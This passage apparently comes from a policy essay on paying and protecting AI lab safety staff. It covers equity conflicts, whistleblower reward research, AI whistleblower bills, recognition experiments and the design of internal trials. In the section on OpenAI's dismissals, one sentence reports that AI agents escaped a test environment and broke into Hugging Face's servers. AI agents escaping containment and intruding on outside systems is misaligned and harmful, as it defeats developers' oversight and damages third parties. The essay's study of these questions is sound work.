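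Critics also worry that evaluators without shares would have less influence, because colleagues might treat them as inspectors rather than as part of the company. Anthropic's structure partly addresses this concern with respect to formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of employee stock that has no economic value but carries a vote on certain limited matters. An evaluator on a cash salary could hold that stock and vote like other employees.

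The same document describes a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of the board. But in Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and most of them have a great deal of money in the company. Paying evaluators in cash has a similar limitation, because it removes the conflict of interest for the people who measure the danger but not for the executives who decide whether to launch.

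The case for cash is therefore strongest for the few people whose judgement can stop a release. For the rest of the safety staff, the gain in independence may be too small to justify losing good recruits. Cash doesn't make anyone fully independent, since an evaluator who annoys her managers can still lose her job.

### Giving the money away

Some people in the industry have tried to reduce their personal stake by promising to donate it. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each founder's equity is worth about $19.9 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion and would lose about $200 million of that if the share price fell 5%.

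Anthropic has also matched employees' donations of equity. It once offered three shares for every one donated, on up to half of an employee's grant, and later one for one on up to a quarter. Matching makes people more generous, but it can also increase their interest in the share price. Suppose the evaluator with $4 million in shares pledges half of them under the older terms. She keeps $2 million, and her chosen charities get $8 million. If a delay cuts the valuation by 5%, she loses $100,000 and the charities lose $400,000. If she cares as much about the charities as about herself, the delay now means a loss of $500,000 to her, compared with $200,000 had she not pledged. She may also find it easier to justify keeping quiet for the charities' benefit than for her own.

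A pledge to give away surplus pay has a similar weakness, though it removes the prospect of personal wealth. One person applying for safety jobs promised friends that, if he joined a frontier lab, he would donate everything he earned above what a less lucrative job would have paid. He already lived well below his means and thought he was indifferent to the money. Almost as soon as he made the promise, and before he had received an offer, he became much less interested in the lab job.

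This is one person's account of his own feelings, and the promise may have put him off for another reason, such as making him think harder about the ethics of the job. But any applicant can easily try the same test. If it mostly discourages the people scrupulous enough to try it, the labs will fill those jobs with people who didn't try it.

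## Whistleblower rewards: experiments, enforcement records and case studies

Employees who hold shares in their company can lose money by reporting its wrongdoing, and a whistleblower reward is meant to outweigh that loss. The United States has long offered such rewards. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company is cheating the government can sue on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of whatever it recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects as a result of their tips. British financial regulators came out against such rewards in 2014. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) says the regulators argued that nobody had shown that rewards produce more or better reports, although some evidence existed even then.

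### Experiments with rewards, duties and thresholds

In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel ran experimental surveys with more than 2,000 employees. They compared four legal ways to encourage reporting: paying for it, protecting people who do it, making it a duty, and punishing people who keep quiet. They found that offering money would reduce reporting in some cases. They also found a "holier-than-thou effect", in which people tend to think themselves more principled than others, so respondents in surveys like theirs may underestimate how much a reward would sway them.

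In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) describe a laboratory experiment in which people could report somebody else's misconduct. Rewards, fines for staying silent and a simple command to report all increased reporting. A command costs nothing and doesn't prompt people to work out what a report is worth. An AI lab could try this by making hazard reporting part of every engineer's job.

Berger, Perreault and Wainberg's *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017) looked for crowding out more directly. Reward programmes often exclude cases below a minimum size. The US tax authority pays only if at least $2 million is in dispute, and the SEC's threshold is $1 million. The researchers studied what happens to frauds below such thresholds. According to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing* (2018), their participants were 166 graduate accounting students, some apparently already working as auditors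 or accountants. They read about a fraud committed by a superior and judged how likely a potential whistleblower was to report it.

Participants thought a report more likely when the whistleblower would receive a reward. But when a reward programme existed and the fraud was too small to qualify, they thought a prompt report less likely than if there had been no programme. Wainberg argues in *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017) that mentioning money leads people to weigh what they would gain and lose instead of asking what is right, and without a reward, reporting doesn't seem worth the risk.

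The result also has possible explanations other than crowding out. Participants expected the whistleblower to wait until the fraud grew past the threshold, but someone who waits may care about the fraud as much as ever and also want the money. People may also take a threshold to mean that the government doesn't mind small frauds. Finally, the participants were predicting what someone else would do. If people think others are more motivated by money than they are themselves, as Feldman and Lobel's results suggest, the participants may have overestimated the effect of money.

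Butler and colleagues had people make the decision themselves, for real money, in 27 sessions with 471 participants at a Californian university. Each firm had a manager and two employees, and six other people in each session played the public. A manager could double the firm's shared earnings by breaking the law, which took $1 from each member of the public. The employees, who got part of the gain, said in advance whether they would report lawbreaking. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50.

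The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that lawbreaking cost them money, and whether they could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

| Public knows about the harm | Public can send faces | Willing to report, no reward | Willing to report, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

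Rewards at least tripled willingness to report in three of the four settings. They worked well in front of an audience, although Bénabou and Tirole's theory of reputation implies that an audience should make them less effective. They failed only where the public knew about the harm but couldn't comment.

Butler and colleagues suggest that knowing the victims were aware of the harm may have strengthened employees' moral motive, which the reward then displaced. But without a reward, 23% of employees were willing to report when the public knew about the harm, compared with 19% when it didn't, so there is little sign of a stronger motive to displace. The groups were also small (the 23% is five people out of 22). The researchers didn't design the experiment to look for this kind of crowding out, and they call their explanations speculation.

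A field experiment in Afghanistan provides better evidence that a reward can displace a moral motive. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 Ministry of Education employees to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Fiorin offered only some of them money for reporting an absence. Some saw examples of the penalties an absent colleague might face, while others received a guarantee that the government would never see their reports.

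The later version of *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* finds that when colleagues faced penalties, a reward lowered the share of employees who reported an absence from 15% to 10%. When reports had no consequences, the reward raised the share from 6% to 12%. If the four groups were equal in size, the reward deterred about 25 of the 510 employees who were offered it for reports that could harm colleagues. Employees were apparently happy to take the money for a harmless report, so the sum wasn't simply too small or insulting. Fiorin concludes that they objected to being paid for hurting someone.

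An AI lab employee is more likely to report a decision by executives than a colleague's absence. But her report could still cost her colleagues money, because most of them own shares. If she also collected a reward, she would profit from making them poorer, which is close to what the Afghan employees refused to do.

According to Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Niklas Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting. The results may conflict partly because the experiments asked people to do different things. Rewards did harm when people couldn't qualify for them or when a colleague would suffer, but otherwise mostly worked.

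### Lawsuits and tips

Real cases involve much larger sums and risks. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 lawsuits in which shareholders accused large American companies of fraud. Butler and colleagues report that employees exposed the fraud in 41% of cases in industries where the False Claims Act could reward them, and in 14% elsewhere. The reward may not explain the whole gap. These industries do a lot of business with the government, and an employee who sees a hospital bill the government for treatment nobody received has unusually clear evidence of fraud.

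*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) offers a better comparison. Three US appeals court decisions increased what whistleblowers could hope to gain under the False Claims Act, but only in the regions those courts cover. The researchers compared these regions with the rest of the country, using more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

The number of lawsuits rose by 6.9% where the rewards had grown. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, the department would probably have dismissed more cases quickly. So there was no flood of bad reports like the one that ended curl's bug bounty. But filing a lawsuit takes far more effort than filing a bug report, and the data end a decade before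 chatbots could draft a plausible complaint.

The study shows that increasing an existing reward brings in somewhat more cases, and that these cases are at least as good. It provides little evidence on whether the existence of a reward weakens a sense of duty, because the False Claims Act already offered rewards everywhere. If being paid at all weakens that sense, as in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's categorical crowding out, the effect would have been the same in both sets of regions.

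It also gives an idea of how often whistleblowers face retaliation. In their lawsuits, more than a third of employees said the company had fired them, about 16% said it had harassed them and about 10% said it had threatened them. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These are claims by people who were suing their employer, so some may be exaggerated.

Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6% (about $6,500) lower in the long run, and that they could expect a reward of about $140,000. That reward would cover more than 20 years of such losses. But the researchers had no salary data, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. The true loss could be much larger, because a whistleblower who lost half her pay but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

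Proposals for AI whistleblower rewards are usually modelled on the SEC's programme. In the 2024 financial year the agency received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. A tipster's actual chance of being paid may differ, because investigations take years and most of the awards must relate to earlier tips. Beri and Baker say the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though nobody knows how much of this wrongdoing the SEC would have found anyway. They also cite criticism that the office has only 30 to 50 employees, which at the 2024 rate is about 500 to 830 tips per employee.

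A large volume of tips can weaken enforcement. In a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour but also more meritless claims. The participants who played prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, so wrongdoers had less to fear than the number of reports would suggest. The experiment tested protection rather than rewards, but a reward gives people at least as much reason to make meritless claims.

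### Whether rewards empty internal channels

Companies often object that employees who can earn a large reward from a regulator will stop telling their managers about problems. This would be serious in an AI lab, because a manager can stop a training run the same afternoon, while a regulator may need months to establish what is happening.

Dey and colleagues found that after the rewards increased, whistleblowers were just as likely as before to have complained inside the company before they sued. This is limited evidence that larger rewards don't discourage internal complaints, because the researchers could see only the complaints that ended in a lawsuit. Suppose that 80 of 100 lawsuits started with an internal complaint, and that companies resolved another 900 complaints without a lawsuit. If larger rewards raised the number of lawsuits to 107, of which 86 started internally, the proportion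 would still be about 80%, even if the number of complaints resolved without a lawsuit had fallen from 900 to 600.

In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki calls the objection unjustified because concern for others is a large part of why people report, inside the company or outside it. Someone who wants a leak fixed has a good reason to first tell the person who can fix it. Beri and Baker's cases are consistent with this. Half of their whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, employees said companies had opened an internal investigation only 6% of the time. Both samples leave out companies that listened, since their employees didn't need to go elsewhere, but they suggest that many whistleblowers go outside because internal reporting failed.

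Rewards could also affect what managers tell their staff. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a defect. In the model, a very large whistleblowing reward can reduce communication between managers and employees, so serious problems may go unresolved. An AI lab could react similarly by letting fewer people see the results of its most worrying tests, which would also leave fewer people able to notice a mistake in them. But labs already restrict access to such results for security reasons, so it would be hard to tell whether a reward had made them more secretive.

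### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers' motives to help design a government office that would receive reports about AI. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and researched each for 1.5 to 3 hours.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) seemed to have a moral motive, 10 had a grudge and eight (27%) had a financial motive. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases in which the researchers couldn't find out whether it had occurred. At least four people received death threats.

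Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases, and in at least 40% the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. In at least 47%, the whistleblower risked losing standing among the people around them. Beri and Baker expect this to be a particular problem in AI because the industry is tight-knit.

The sample is badly skewed towards famous, successful cases. The report got through in every case, and journalists may prefer whistleblowers who have noble motives and can be named. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and they compared several sources for each case to guard against flattering accounts. They also cite a study of people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. Those whistleblowers could expect a share of the money recovered, yet they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This suggests that moral motives can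 survive the prospect of a reward, although the evidence is again self-reported.

The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees who discover a fraud, ten report it out of conscience and another 20 would have reported it for a reward, but nobody offers one. A study of those who came forward would find only moral motives and miss the 20 whom money could have persuaded.

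Beri and Baker recommend rewards despite these findings, relying mainly on other people's research and citing Wallmeier's review, economic theory and the SEC's record. They take crowding out seriously but think the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. They also suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the fines are very large, because whistleblowers at top labs give up such lucrative careers. The reward should always be smaller than the fine, or an employee and her company could arrange a violation and share the profit.

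They add that auditors and others who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing might not need the full reward. That exception could cover much of an AI lab's safety staff.

### What the law protects and what it pays for

Laws and bills on AI mostly protect whistleblowers without paying them.

| Law or proposal | Reports it covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and violations of the act | None |
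| New York's RAISE Act | Concerns companies' own safety plans and incident reports; staff rely on the state's general whistleblower law | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public even if they are legal | None |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Illegal exports of advanced chips | 10% to 30% of the fine |

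*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) favours the AI Whistleblower Protection Act because many of the worst risks from AI aren't yet illegal. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Koch runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, so the paper is an advocate's assessment, but its central point about risks that are still legal is hard to dispute.

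The same point limits rewards that are paid as a share of a penalty, because a regulator can't fine a lab for a danger that breaks no law. An employee who warns that a legal model could help somebody make a weapon might get protection under the federal bills, but she would get no reward. Rewards suit chip smuggling much better, because the offence is clear and the fines can be large. The SEC could also pay an employee who showed that an AI lab had misled investors about its safety work.

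Sayidali and colleagues also identify gaps in the protection. The bills don't specify whether cancelling an employee's equity, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit paperwork when Daniel Kokotajlo resigned, counts as retaliation. A court might decide that it does, or that shares in a private company are too speculative to value. The paper proposes adding a sentence that names equity clawback as unlawful retaliation, but that wouldn't necessarily stop a company from excluding a former employee from its tender offers.

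The bills also make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but this helps only after she has spoken. An employee who is still deciding may not know that the agreement is void, or may not want to spend years proving it. The SEC deals with this by treating imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one case in the 2024 financial year led to an $18 million penalty. The bills don't protect outside researchers who test models without pay, although a lab can cut off their access if it dislikes what they find.

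### A reward against a year's equity

Suppose California began paying whistleblowers 30% of the fines under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. An engineer whose report led to the maximum fine would receive $300,000. If she thought the chance of that was 10%, her expected reward would be $30,000.

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so $30,000 is about one week's worth. The reward would exceed her expected loss only if reporting raised her chance of losing a year's stock by less than two percentage points. If she put that chance at one in three, roughly the share of employees in the lawsuits Dey and colleagues studied who said they had been fired, her expected loss would be $500,000. The fine would have to be about $17 million for her expected reward to match that loss.

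Better protection could be worth more to her than the reward. A law that cut her chance of losing the equity from one in three to one in four would save her an expected $125,000, more than four times the expected reward. The reward would matter more to a clerk at a shipping company who earns $50,000 a year and notices crates of smuggled chips, because an expected $30,000 is more than half of her annual salary.

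A small reward might be worse for the engineer than none, because it wouldn't compensate her for the risk but would let colleagues say she did it for the money. Requiring a minimum fine before paying rewards could add to the problem. If lawmakers copied the SEC's $1 million threshold, she would get no reward for any fine below California's maximum, and Berger and colleagues' participants thought people were less likely to report promptly in that situation.

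### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but it didn't say publicly what each person had done.

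Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak had been a contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

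*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) gives the other two accounts. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning comprehensible to people. He says he was told that he had lost OpenAI's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says that she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and that she reported it within minutes.

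A lab can have good reasons to dismiss someone who shares confidential material, even with a respected evaluator, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of people who embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without knowing what the three shared, and the answer may differ for each of them.

On either account, a whistleblower reward would have been irrelevant. None of the three is known to have reported a violation that could lead to a fine, and Korbak says he was only doing his job. Protection is closer to what they needed, but the current proposals might not have provided it. The federal bills cover warnings about danger, but it isn't clear that they would cover an employee's routine conversations with a private evaluator. A written rule about what Korbak could tell METR might have helped him more than any of these proposals.

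The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the dismissals and the company's statements about them had discouraged people from speaking freely. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) describes the company's statement as a response to the claim that safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. If staff are afraid, OpenAI's denial may not reassure them much, because they can't check it. An engineer who sees three colleagues lose their jobs will revise her estimate of the risk of speaking up, whether or not the company had a good reason to fire them.

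For people with this much equity, protection therefore seems to matter more than a reward of the usual size. But protection depends on proving why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even under a good law, she would have to contest the reason for her dismissal in court, possibly for years.

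## Incentive designs that protect the motivation of safety staff

A lab can't decide how courts treat retaliation, but it can decide what to pay its staff for, in what form and when, and who judges their work. Economists have tested recognition in large randomised field experiments. The best-known rules on paying people who check risks come from bank regulators, who wrote them in response to the financial crisis that began in 2007.

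### Acts or outcomes

It is safer to pay safety staff for work that is valuable whatever it finds, such as completing a test the team specified in advance. There is little direct evidence that bonuses for low incident counts suppress reports, but such bonuses plainly give people a reason not to report incidents. Transocean's bonus formula failed even though nobody hid the deaths.

Bank regulators wanted pay to depend more on outcomes, but for people who take risks on a firm's behalf. The Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, recommends in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) that bonuses shrink or disappear when a firm or business unit does badly. It adds that two employees who earn the firm the same short-run profit but take different risks should not get the same pay. The equivalent risk-taker at an AI lab is the executive who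 launches a model, and she should lose money if the launch goes badly.

An evaluator is in a different position because her results help determine how dangerous people think the model is. If her bonus depended on a good outcome, she would have a financial stake in her own findings. The Forum makes a similar argument about risk-control staff at banks, who make sure the figures used to set other people's bonuses are accurate. If short-term measures strongly affect their own pay, they lose their independence.

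### Recognition or cash

Two of the economists who studied the Zambian health workers also tested non-cash rewards. For *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) worked with a public health organisation in Lusaka that trained hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms and explain HIV prevention. They randomly assigned 205 neighbourhood clusters to four groups. Stylists in the first group got nothing for a sale, those in the second and third earned margins of 10% and 90% respectively, and those in the fourth got a thermometer-shaped display for the shop, which was stamped with a star for each sale.

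| Reward | Projected sales over a year if every trained stylist had received it |
|---|---|
| None | 10,686 condoms |
| 10% margin | 11,938 |
| 90% margin | 12,504 |
| Stars on a public display | 22,496 |

The stars doubled sales, and the effect lasted all year, so it wasn't just novelty. To check whether customers bought more because the display advertised the product, the researchers gave some stylists in the other groups a similar display whose stars showed average sales in the area, and it had no effect.

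The cash rewards probably had little effect because they were so small. The average stylist restocked nine packs in the year, so even the 90% margin would have earned her about 4,050 kwacha, roughly 1% of an average salon's weekly income. Cash did increase sales among the poorest stylists, but AI lab staff are at the other end of the income range. A $5,000 award is about 0.3% of OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025, so it could easily fail to change anyone's behaviour even if it didn't crowd out their motivation.

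In this experiment, multiplying the margin by nine raised projected sales by only 5%. There was also no sign that the small margin was worse than none, whereas the tiny payment in the IQ-test experiment was. The popular advice to pay enough or not at all therefore has weak support, and "enough" could be a great deal of money for people as rich as many AI researchers.

The most encouraging result is that rewards worked better on the more committed stylists. During training, the stylists received some money that they could keep or give to a charity for HIV patients, and those who gave more responded more strongly to both cash and stars. The pattern in Senegal was the opposite, possibly because many of the Senegalese had just given freely, whereas the stylists had never sold health products and so had no unpaid habit for a reward to disturb. Safety researchers are more like the Senegalese in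 this respect, because they already report flaws every week without a bonus.

Recognition can distort work, as money can. Ashraf and colleagues cite Larkin's study of a software firm that gave a gold star and company-wide recognition to employees who reached an annual target. Employees apparently gave up about $27,000 of revenue to get this award. If a lab gave a star for every hazard report, some people would file trivial reports to earn stars.

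Publicity is also riskier in a lab than in a hair salon. The stars worked better where more neighbouring salons had them, presumably because stylists cared what their peers saw. But a star for reporting a hazard may reveal who exposed a colleague's mistake. A lab could publicise the finding but name the person who reported it only if she agrees.

Equity is the worst form for a safety award. It increases the recipient's stake in the valuation that her next report might lower.

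### Announced or unexpected

In laboratory experiments, surprise rewards did not clearly reduce people's interest, while rewards promised for a task often did. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested an award that was close to a surprise on the German-language Wikipedia, where many new volunteers soon stop editing. Each month, a script and a manual check narrowed about 3,000 newcomers to about 370 who had made real contributions. Gallus then randomly chose 150 of them to receive a small graphic award on their personal page and a place on an official list, with no money or career benefit.

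In an 11-month study of 4,007 people, the award increased the share of newcomers who were still active the next month by 20% (a rise from 30% to 36%, for example, would be a 20% increase). The share who later contributed to articles rose by 13%. Winners were more likely to do dull coordination and maintenance work, and more of them were still active in each of the next four quarters.

This is good evidence that recognition can keep volunteers working, but other things may have contributed to the effect. New Wikipedia editors get more warnings than welcomes, so any friendly message might have helped. Winners could also receive higher awards later from a panel of experienced editors, which may account for some of the lasting difference. The experiment measured how much people contributed, which may be easier to influence than whether they will tell an executive something unwelcome.

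If a lab hands out surprise bonuses every December, staff will expect them by the third year. The Wikipedia scheme partly avoided this problem. It was public, but its page gave no performance criteria beyond having started to contribute the previous month, so nobody could work towards a target. A lab could similarly ask respected researchers to choose good safety work to reward after the fact, without a points system. But a prize without criteria makes favouritism more likely, or at least the suspicion of it.

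### Individual or team

The evidence is weakest on whether to pay teams or individuals. Duke's hospitals paid teams but didn't compare this with paying individuals. A team award probably makes colleagues more receptive to reports and avoids the secrecy that paying only the first reporter encourages, although people who report nothing share the money.

A lab could instead give the team computing time for its next safety study. Jan Leike's complaint at OpenAI was about computing power, and hardly anyone would suspect an engineer of reporting a hazard to get her team more of it. This idea is untested, and the computing time should only be an extra, because a safety team's basic resources shouldn't depend on winning prizes.

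### Immediate or deferred

The Financial Stability Forum recommends that banks defer bonuses until they can see how the risks turned out. Suppose a lab promises an executive $900,000 for launching a model. If it pays her on launch day, a disaster 18 months later doesn't reduce her bonus. If it pays $300,000 at the end of each of the next three years, the same disaster can cost her the remaining $600,000.

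Deferral also gives her a reason to hide the disaster until the third year is over, so it works only if someone else has access to the logs and decides whether a serious failure has happened.

Labs should usually pay safety staff their awards soon after the work is done. A lab can threaten to withhold money it has promised but not yet paid, so an evaluator waiting for three years of deferred bonuses has more to lose by annoying her managers than one who has already been paid. This advice is based on reasoning about incentives rather than experiments.

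### Who judges the work

Before the crisis, according to the Forum, bonuses at banks depended heavily on negotiations between senior managers and the heads of business units, and risk was rarely a main consideration. The Forum recommends that risk-control staff's pay not depend on the business they check, and that people in that business have no influence over it. It also recommends paying these staff enough, because poorly paid checkers may be less able and have less authority. At an AI lab, the head of product would have no say in an evaluator's bonus, and the bonus wouldn't depend on the launch date.

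In September 2009, the Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board, added standards calling for a bank's remuneration committee to exercise independent judgement and work closely with its risk committee. Major firms had changed their pay structures in response by March 2010, according to a Board press release quoted by Corporate Law and Governance (2010). Raja (2010), in *Different approaches in G20 reform of bank compensation*, reported that countries still differed on key issues. A later review found remuneration committees at virtually all the firms surveyed, and Hamilton (2011), in *financial stability board report*, notes that most of these firms had committees made up entirely or mainly of independent directors.

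These findings are about adoption, and a bank can adopt a rule without becoming safer. The Forum warned that inattentive firms might respond to pressure with policies that look compliant but lack substance. The effect on risk would also be hard to measure because governments changed many other banking rules after the crisis. The rule is still sensible for AI labs to copy, because the conflict of interest is so similar and keeping product managers out of the decision has little downside.

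Some labs already have bodies that could help run safety awards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which may reverse decisions, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. A board committee won't have time to grade individual reports, but it could set the total for awards and hear complaints. Researchers from other teams or outside organisations could grade the reports, but the lab would have to check that these graders don't answer to the same executive as the product team.

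### Incentives in the EU code of practice

AI developers can follow a voluntary European Union code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers. Measure 8.3 commits companies that follow it to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what one looks like. One is that the company sets incentives and gives risk staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. Others are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that reporting channels are actively used and lead to appropriate action.

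Measure 8.1 is more specific about structure. A company can satisfy it partly by having an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. This resembles the banking rule, but neither measure sets the amount, form or timing of risk staff's pay. Because the signs of a healthy culture are only examples, a lab could give its evaluators large equity grants and cite its survey results as evidence of a healthy culture instead.

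Paying staff for each report could even make a lab look better on these signs than it is. Staff would file more reports, which counts as active use of the reporting channels, but they would have less time to act on the reports.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, published guidance on this part of the code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It focuses on how companies should divide responsibilities and covers risk culture in less depth.

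### Removing the penalty for speaking up

A lab can also get more reports by reducing the risk to the people who write them. Suppose an engineer can report a trivial flaw without risk, but reporting a serious one would embarrass her manager, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that this would cost her a $50,000 promotion, an expected loss of $10,000. If the lab offers $5,000 per report, she gains $5,000 from reporting the trivial flaw but still expects to lose $5,000 from reporting the serious one. If the lab instead removes the threat to her promotion, she loses nothing by reporting the serious flaw and has no new reason to report the trivial one.

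Removing a penalty also avoids most of the ways payment might crowd out duty. Colleagues can't suspect an employee of reporting for the money, and she has no payment to weigh against her conscience. The argument is strong, but the evidence is indirect. Employees of a retail chain seem to have reported fewer minor injuries when reporting one meant taking a drug test, and famous whistleblowers often feared retaliation. Protection can also have side effects, as it increased meritless claims in the experiment with mock prosecutors.

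The harder problem is that much of the penalty is informal. A manager can give someone duller work without ever mentioning her report, and a promise not to retaliate costs the lab nothing to make. A lab could do several things that staff can check:

- end team bonuses that an honest report would cancel
- give up any power to cancel vested shares or exclude critics from share sales
- write down what staff may tell outside evaluators
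- have someone outside the reporter's chain of command review her next two appraisals
- publish how promotions and departures among people who raised concerns compare with those of similar colleagues

The EU code lists dismissal, demotion and negative evaluations among the forms of retaliation that a company with a healthy culture avoids. It covers people who publish information about serious risks or give it to the authorities. It doesn't clearly cover an engineer who tells only her own manager, so a lab that wants early warnings should write a broader rule.

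### Designs for the four payments

| Payment | Likely to help | Likely to harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Prompt replies and payment for demonstrated flaws, including ones that work only some of the time | Opening it to staff and paying only the first to report | Outsiders keep reporting if someone answers, while staff would gain by keeping half-understood flaws secret |
| Safety bonus | A modest team award for useful work already done, judged outside the product line | A team bonus for a year without incidents | Colleagues should gain from an honest report or at least lose nothing |
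| Equity | Cash of equal value for the few people whose findings can stop a launch | Shares that the company can cancel or stop people selling | Evaluators shouldn't lose money by delaying a product or fear losing it by leaving |
| Whistleblower reward | A large reward on top of strong protection, with a low minimum fine | A small reward with a high minimum fine and weak protection | A small reward raises doubts about motives without covering the loss of a career |

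The bonus row applies to engineers whose main job isn't safety. For safety researchers who report flaws as part of their work, a good salary and occasional recognition are probably safer than any payment linked to reports.

### A trial with 20 teams

A lab could test a reporting award on its own staff. Suppose it has 20 engineering teams that each file about two hazard reports a month. For six months, it offers ten randomly chosen teams an award for useful reports, while the other ten carry on as before. If the award had no effect, each group would file about 120 reports in that time.

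Even if the award had no effect, the totals would often differ by 15 or so by chance, and the gap would have to reach about 30 to be statistically significant. The trial would have an 80% chance of finding a significant gap only if the award raised reporting by about 40%, from 120 reports to 168. If the award raised reporting by 20%, the trial would miss the effect about two times in three.

That calculation assumes that all teams naturally report at the same rate. In practice, rates differ, and people on the same team share a manager and habits, so 120 reports from ten teams contain less information than 120 unrelated ones. If teams' usual six-month totals varied around 12 with a standard deviation of 6, the award would have to roughly double reporting for the lab to detect an effect. The lab could also count each team's reports for six months beforehand and adjust for them. If each team's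 rate otherwise stayed steady, the lab could then detect a rise of about 60%.

The trial could therefore detect an effect as large as those in the hospital studies, where reports often rose several times over, but not one as small as the 7% to 15% that a doubled bug bounty seems to produce. Several labs could run the same trial and pool their results.

The lab should measure more than the number of reports.

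| What to measure | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality | Reviewers grade reports without knowing which team wrote them | More reports but no more useful ones |
| Speed of escalation | Hours from the first odd result to a report reaching someone who can stop the work | Staff hold reports back to polish them or to meet a target |
| Unpaid safety work | A sample of code reviews, extra tests and help given to other teams | Staff neglect whatever earns no award |
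| Behaviour after the award ends | The same measures for another six months | Teams that had the award fall below teams that never did |

An increase in reports could still mean that the work has become more dangerous. The lab could plant the same number of harmless faults in every team's systems and count how many each team reports. It should tell staff in general terms that it does this, because people who discover a secret test may trust the reporting system less.

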